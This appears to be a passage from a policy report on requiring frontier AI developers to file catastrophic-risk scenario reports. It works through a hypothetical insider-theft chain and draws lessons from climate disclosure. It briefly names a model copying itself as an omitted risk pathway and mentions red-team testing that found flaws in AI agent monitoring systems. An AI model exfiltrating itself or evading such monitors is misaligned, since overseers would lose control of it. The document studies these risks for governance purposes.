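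Tarn's initiating event is an attempt by an employee or contractor, within the next 12 months, to copy the unfiltered model for a criminal group. Tarn considers one such attempt and gives its evidence for each step:

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An insider tries to steal the model | 0.5 | Security staff's judgement, based on two past thefts of other files |
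| 2. The insider gets past the access controls | 0.2 | A review of staff permissions and tests with ordinary accounts |
| 3. A copy leaves the company before anyone stops it | 0.1 | Ten drills, in one of which the copy got out |
| 4. The group uses it in an attack that does over $1 billion of damage | 0.3 | Median of eight outside experts, whose answers ranged from 0.05 to 0.6 |

The safeguards are a system that flags large outgoing transfers and a rule that two people must approve access to the model's files. The trigger for action is more than two failures in the next ten drills. If that happens, Tarn will withdraw the unfiltered version from all contractors within a day and restore access only after it has fixed the fault and passed another ten drills.

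The chance of the whole chain is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003, or 0.3% a year. But suppose staff knew about the drills in advance, and outside testers who repeat them without warning get a copy out five times in ten. Step 3 then rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the result becomes 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.015, or 1.5% a year. Readers need to see the assumption about the drills because it changes the result fivefold.

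If Tarn's limit for this outcome is 1% a year, that assumption also decides whether the risk is acceptable. The other three steps multiply to 0.03, so the monitoring must stop at least two thirds of the copies to keep the total at or below 1%. One failure in ten drills suggests that it does, but monitoring that failed a third of the time would still produce one failure or none in about 10% of sets of ten drills. Tarn should therefore publish the number of drills as well as the 0.1.

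Multiplying the steps' probabilities can also give the wrong total when the steps depend on each other. Suppose 100 insiders try to steal the model. Twenty could get past the access controls and ten could evade the monitoring. If these abilities are unrelated, about two people have both (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). But if the ten who can evade the monitoring are system administrators who also have access to the model, all ten could succeed. Half of those who get past the access controls then get a copy out, so step 3 should be 0.5 and the total is again 1.5%. Tarn's drills used ordinary accounts, so they would not have revealed this dependence.

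Jackson and colleagues say that most current AI risk models assume steps are independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified". For example, a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Measuring every connection is hard because the number of pairs grows quickly, from six for four steps to 45 for ten. Tarn could at least say which steps it treated as independent and recalculate the result for the pair most likely to be linked.

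It should also list the pathways it left out. Outside hackers could steal the model, a thief could take a backup from Tarn's cloud provider, or the model could copy itself. If each of these also had a 0.3% chance of ending in a catastrophe, independent of the others, the total for all four pathways would be about 1.2%, above Tarn's limit. Workshop participants warned that many current estimates may be lower bounds because they leave out pathways. A company can still use lower bounds to compare safeguards, but not to show that a model is safe.

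The entry has some use even if every number in the table is poor. A reader might ask why contractors need the unfiltered version, and Tarn could remove this danger by withdrawing their access, without settling whether step 4's probability is 0.05 or 0.6. Murray and colleagues likewise say of their method that setting out the chain can reveal where to intervene before anyone estimates a probability.

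### Who should write the scenarios

British companies that chose their own climate scenarios could leave out the most alarming one, while banks that relied on the NGFS scenarios were all exposed to the same errors in the damage function behind them. An AI developer that wrote its own scenarios would have the same temptation as the British companies and might choose dangers it already handles well. But officials would struggle to write good scenarios alone, because the developer knows far more than they do about its unreleased models and internal systems.

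Most proposals divide the work between developers and outsiders. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches an arrangement in which regulators require developers to build the scenarios and estimates, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop also wanted developers to produce the baseline and outsiders to challenge or extend it with their own information.

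Financial authorities have already begun to write AI scenarios. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank is analysing how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and financial markets (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). A taskforce of a joint group of authorities and industry has also published two "severe-but-plausible" scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies, so that banks and other financial firms can test their defences. A regulator could give AI developers the same scenarios and ask how their models might contribute to the attacks and whether the developers would notice. The banks' answers would help describe the resulting damage, which is the part of the scenario a developer knows least about.

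A sensible rule would have the regulator name a few initiating events, such as the theft of a model, and have each developer work out the steps that would follow inside its own company. Each developer should also add at least one scenario, since officials will miss some. To limit shared errors, the regulator could ask for two estimates based on different assumptions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such estimates can be useful even when their totals differ widely, as long as the same safeguard would help most in both.

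### How to keep them severe

New Zealand's law required a scenario with at least 3°C of warming, so companies could not leave out severe climate change. AI has no equivalent of temperature, but a legislature could specify how severe the outcomes must be. It could require one scenario that meets the threshold for catastrophic risk in state law and another that is much worse, such as a million deaths. Developers could then no longer describe only incidents that end within an hour, though they could still describe a disaster and dismiss it as almost impossible.

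A reverse stress test makes a disaster harder to dismiss, because the developer has to start from it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that this method suits AI agents, because analysts generally cannot list the agents' dangerous scenarios in advance. Tarn would assume that a criminal group already had its unfiltered model and ask how the group got it. Tarn might then notice the backup at its cloud provider, which it missed when it started from a dishonest insider.

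Working backwards still depends on what people can imagine. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes structured, imaginative exercises to generate hypothetical disasters, because many possible harms from frontier AI have "neither occurred nor been meaningfully imagined". But a regulator could then receive many vivid stories and have no good way to choose between them.

Developers could also exclude scenarios by calling them implausible. In one safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a catastrophic outcome counts as plausible only if the developer can identify a causal pathway to it and define a threat scenario that it can simulate. This standard is reasonable for choosing which tests to run, but as a reporting rule it would let developers omit dangers because nobody had yet worked out how they might happen, even though those dangers may need the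 most attention.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Touzet and colleagues say that safety cases should use the results of scenario analysis but cannot replace it, because their writers do not set out to map every route to harm or estimate how likely each one is. If a law accepted safety cases alone, developers would probably submit good arguments for releasing models but few descriptions of how a release might go wrong.

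The simplest protection is to require developers to assume that a named safeguard has failed. A bank in a stress test cannot argue that the recession won't happen. Tarn would likewise have to assume that its monitoring missed the theft, then explain how it would find out, whom it would warn and what it could still do about the stolen copy.

Outsiders should also test safeguards by trying to break them. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Testing like this could improve a scenario more than adding many pages of analysis.

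### Who should read the full version

Investors made little use of climate reports, so publication alone is unlikely to discipline developers. Publishing everything could also help attackers, and American courts may object more to compelled public predictions than to confidential ones. But if only officials read the reports, the public has to trust those officials to notice a bad one.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggested giving different readers different information. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, incidents, near misses and safeguards. Governments would also receive details of how developers train and use their models. The public is not among the recipients. Developers would receive each other's information only if they contributed reports themselves, which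 gives each company a reason to take part. Three of the ten researchers did the work at Google DeepMind, which would have to file such reports.

Adding a public version to this plan, Tarn could divide its entry as follows:

| Reader | What Tarn would provide |
|---|---|
| Public | An outline of the scenario, a range for the overall chance, the main assumptions and omissions, the trigger and the promised decision |
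| Other developers and independent experts | The kinds of safeguard that failed in drills and how Tarn fixed them |
| Regulator and auditor | The full chain, drill records, individual expert estimates and any weaknesses not yet fixed |

Delaney and colleagues would publish less of the insider-theft scenario. In their template for reports on internal use, companies put evidence about misbehaving models in a public summary and evidence about dishonest insiders in a confidential annex, because the latter could help future insiders. They are right that drill records should stay confidential. But publishing the outline and the promised decision would give a thief little help, and if a developer could keep the entire scenario secret, the public would not know whether it had considered insider theft at all.

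Delaying publication can also help. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving sensitive facts about how models are related to auditors and regulators first, then publishing them a little later. They also warn that if a developer reveals it has moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, its competitors may feel pressure to do the same. A regulator should therefore probably learn of such a shift before competitors do.

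Confidential reports are useful only if their recipients can understand and protect them. Kolt and colleagues say that a government recipient needs information security, technical competence, independence, and the staff and legal powers to respond. A legislature that cannot fund such an agency should require short public reports instead, because they are better than long confidential ones that nobody competent reads.

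### Who should check the substance

New Zealand's regulator learned most when a climate scientist checked the data behind the reports, but the audits Illinois will require will mainly check procedure. A procedural auditor would confirm that Tarn ran ten drills and recorded one failure, while someone checking the substance would ask whether staff knew about the drills and why nobody tested an administrator's account.

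*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes giving outside auditors deep, secure access to non-public information so that they can verify safety claims. It also proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" that shows readers how much they have to take on trust. A low level might mean that the auditor saw only documents the developer had selected. These proposals would be an improvement, because developers can currently influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessors publish. The paper also says that auditors need meaningful standards to audit against, but such standards barely exist for catastrophic scenarios.

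Nobody can check a 0.3% estimate by waiting to see what happens, since even 1.5% a year would usually mean decades without a disaster. Checkers can still test parts of the estimate by repeating the drills, changing each figure to see which ones matter, and using trials in which novices attempt a task with and without a model. Jackson and colleagues recommend partial checks like these, but even if every part passes, the developer may have left out an important pathway.

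The checker's independence matters as much as access. The workshop's participants objected to the same organisation helping a developer and later auditing it, and one research priority from the workshop is assigning evaluators at random. An auditor could not then win next year's contract by being lenient this year. With perhaps 15 developers, a regulator could easily arrange random assignment, although few organisations have enough expertise to be on the list.

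### What a scenario should oblige a developer to do

A New Zealand company could report a severe climate risk and do nothing about it. That is easier to defend for a company whose own investors bear the loss than for a developer that endangers other people. At the least, an AI law could require each scenario to end with a trigger and a decision, as Tarn's does, and penalise a developer that ignores its own trigger.

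*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) would go further by having developers first set a maximum acceptable level of risk, such as a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They would then turn that limit into pairs of measurable thresholds. For example, if a model reaches a certain score on a hacking test, its safeguards must block a certain share of attacks. If the safeguards can't do that, development stops until they can.

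In principle, they want regulators to set the acceptable risk through a democratic process, as in aviation, where the American authority allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The case for this is strong, because the people who would bear most of the harm have no say in a developer's own limit. But engineers can estimate how often aircraft parts fail, whereas Tarn's estimate moved from 0.3% to 1.5% because of how it ran ten drills. If the law banned any risk above 1%, Tarn's managers would have a strong incentive to find reasons for keeping the 0.1.

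Until estimates improve, the law should tie consequences mainly to what people can observe. An inspector can count failed drills, but a company and its regulator could argue for years about the true probability. The calculation still helps them choose the trigger. In Tarn's case, it showed that monitoring would break the 1% limit if it failed more than a third of the time, so Tarn set its trigger at more than two failures in ten drills. With so few drills, that leaves only a small margin for bad luck.

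### How liability affects candour

Company directors in New Zealand worried about personal liability for statements about the distant future. AI developers have a more immediate worry. If someone steals Tarn's model after the outside testers extracted five copies, victims' lawyers will use the test results to show that Tarn knew it could be stolen. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may therefore lead some developers to test less rigorously.

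Like Jackson and colleagues, they recommend safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences of honest reporting. A broad safe harbour could let Tarn report the failed drills, change nothing and escape liability for the theft. A narrower one would protect Tarn from liability for its estimates and for writing them down, but not for failing to act on a weakness it had found.

Staying ignorant of its risks may not protect a developer from liability. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, explain that American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, even if the whole industry did less. In a 1932 case, a court held that a tugboat's owner had breached its duty of care by not having a working radio receiver aboard, although going without one was common. The court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the cargo lost. A court could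 similarly find that a developer should have run cheap drills to protect a dangerous model. Good records of such drills could help a developer defend itself.

They also suggest encouraging developers to document their safety work properly by capping their liability for accidents, as a 1957 law does for the American nuclear industry. A cap seems too generous a reward for writing reports, because it would reduce the share of the damage that the company pays for without reducing the damage itself.

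### How often to renew the reports

Climate reports usually appear once a year, and some New Zealand organisations referred readers to the previous year's scenarios. The proposals for AI tie reporting more closely to events. Delaney and colleagues would require a new report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting test scores for internal models at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

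Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that updating reports on a fixed schedule alone would not work. Developers would update too rarely during periods of fast change and waste effort at other times. A report might need revision after a new model, a new kind of attack, or a test that disproves an assumption. But if only such events require an update, a developer may put it off by deciding that its new model is not "substantially" more capable. Adding a fixed deadline, perhaps a year, would limit how long it could postpone the work.

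Developers that keep a list of assumptions, with the evidence for each, can revise only the ones that changed instead of rewriting everything each time. Suppose Tarn's next model is much better at attacking industrial systems, and the experts raise step 4 from 0.3 to 0.6. With the corrected drill result, the total doubles from 1.5% to 3%. Tarn needs to update one row, explain the change and reconsider whether contractors should have access. A two-page update published before the model goes into use is more useful than a polished report six months later.

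### Advice from climate finance

ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors* is a column by Dan Firger, a consultant whose firm interviewed dozens of people involved in the TCFD and other climate finance projects. The firm later published a white paper, "From Carbon to Code", with the Omidyar Network, an investor in Anthropic. Firger says climate disclosure succeeded because financial regulators backed it, it had a simple message that climate was a business issue, and it was introduced gradually over a decade. He blames part of the later backlash on "mission creep" into wider social and political questions, and says too many overlapping initiatives confused investors.

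The warning about overlap applies to AI, since California, New York and the European Union already ask for similar information in different forms. Delaney and colleagues designed their template to satisfy all three. The warning about mission creep is also useful, because a duty limited to a few catastrophes would be easier to enforce and defend than one that also covered bias, jobs and electricity use, which other laws can address.

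Firger's other advice suits investors better than legislators. He recommends basing the case for managing AI risks on financial materiality and working through financial regulators instead of technology ministries. Financial regulators know how to run scenario exercises, but financial materiality would steer developers towards risks to their shareholders. Firger also calls for a faster timetable, recognising that AI developers will not have a decade to get used to the rules.

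### The case against any scenario duty

Scenario reports can create false comfort. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Safety problems persisted although the formal procedures looked satisfactory. Tarn's original 0.3% could also create false comfort. Because it looks like a measurement, a busy official might never ask about the drills, and a politician might repeat it as proof that the model is safe.

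Adding detail to a scenario can increase false comfort. A chain of 20 steps looks more scientific than a chain of four, but it may contain 16 more guesses. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants were sceptical of greater complexity for this reason. Ranges and lists of omissions reduce the problem but don't solve it, because readers tend to remember a single number. A legislature worried about false comfort could forbid developers from using an overall estimate as evidence that a model is safe, and require the promised decisions to be published more prominently than the probabilities.

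The reports would cost a trivial amount for companies that spend billions on training models, but the staff time they take might not be trivial. Few experts understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and developers need the same people to build safeguards. If a developer has 50 such staff, each working 48 weeks a year, and every quarterly report takes ten of them three weeks, the reports use 120 of the 2,400 weeks available, or 5%. The share could be much higher in a month when a dangerous new model is nearly ready.

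Some of that time would still benefit safety, because running drills and finding out who has access to the model are useful even if nobody reports them. Legal review and formatting don't have that benefit. Campos and colleagues point out that developers can build their scenarios and set thresholds before a model finishes training, which keeps much of the work out of the last weeks before release. Limiting reports to perhaps five scenarios, and having several governments accept the same form, would reduce the burden further. If a developer still had to pull people off urgent repairs to meet a deadline, the regulator should be able to postpone the deadline.

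Even confidential reports could leak, as California's charity filings did, and a collection of reports describing developers' unfixed weaknesses would attract capable thieves. The regulator could reduce this danger by reading the most sensitive records at the developer's offices, as Illinois auditors may have to do. Copies would then exist in fewer places, but officials would find it harder to compare companies.

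The hardest objection to answer is that governments should require safety measures instead of scenarios describing what happens without them. If officials already know that contractors should not have access to unfiltered models, they can ban that access today. A scenario duty is most useful for dangers that officials do not yet know how to regulate, but the estimates will be least reliable for those dangers. A legislature that still wanted to try the duty could let it expire after three years unless the regulator had compared the reports with developers' internal records and found that the reports led to changes in safeguards, releases or access rules.
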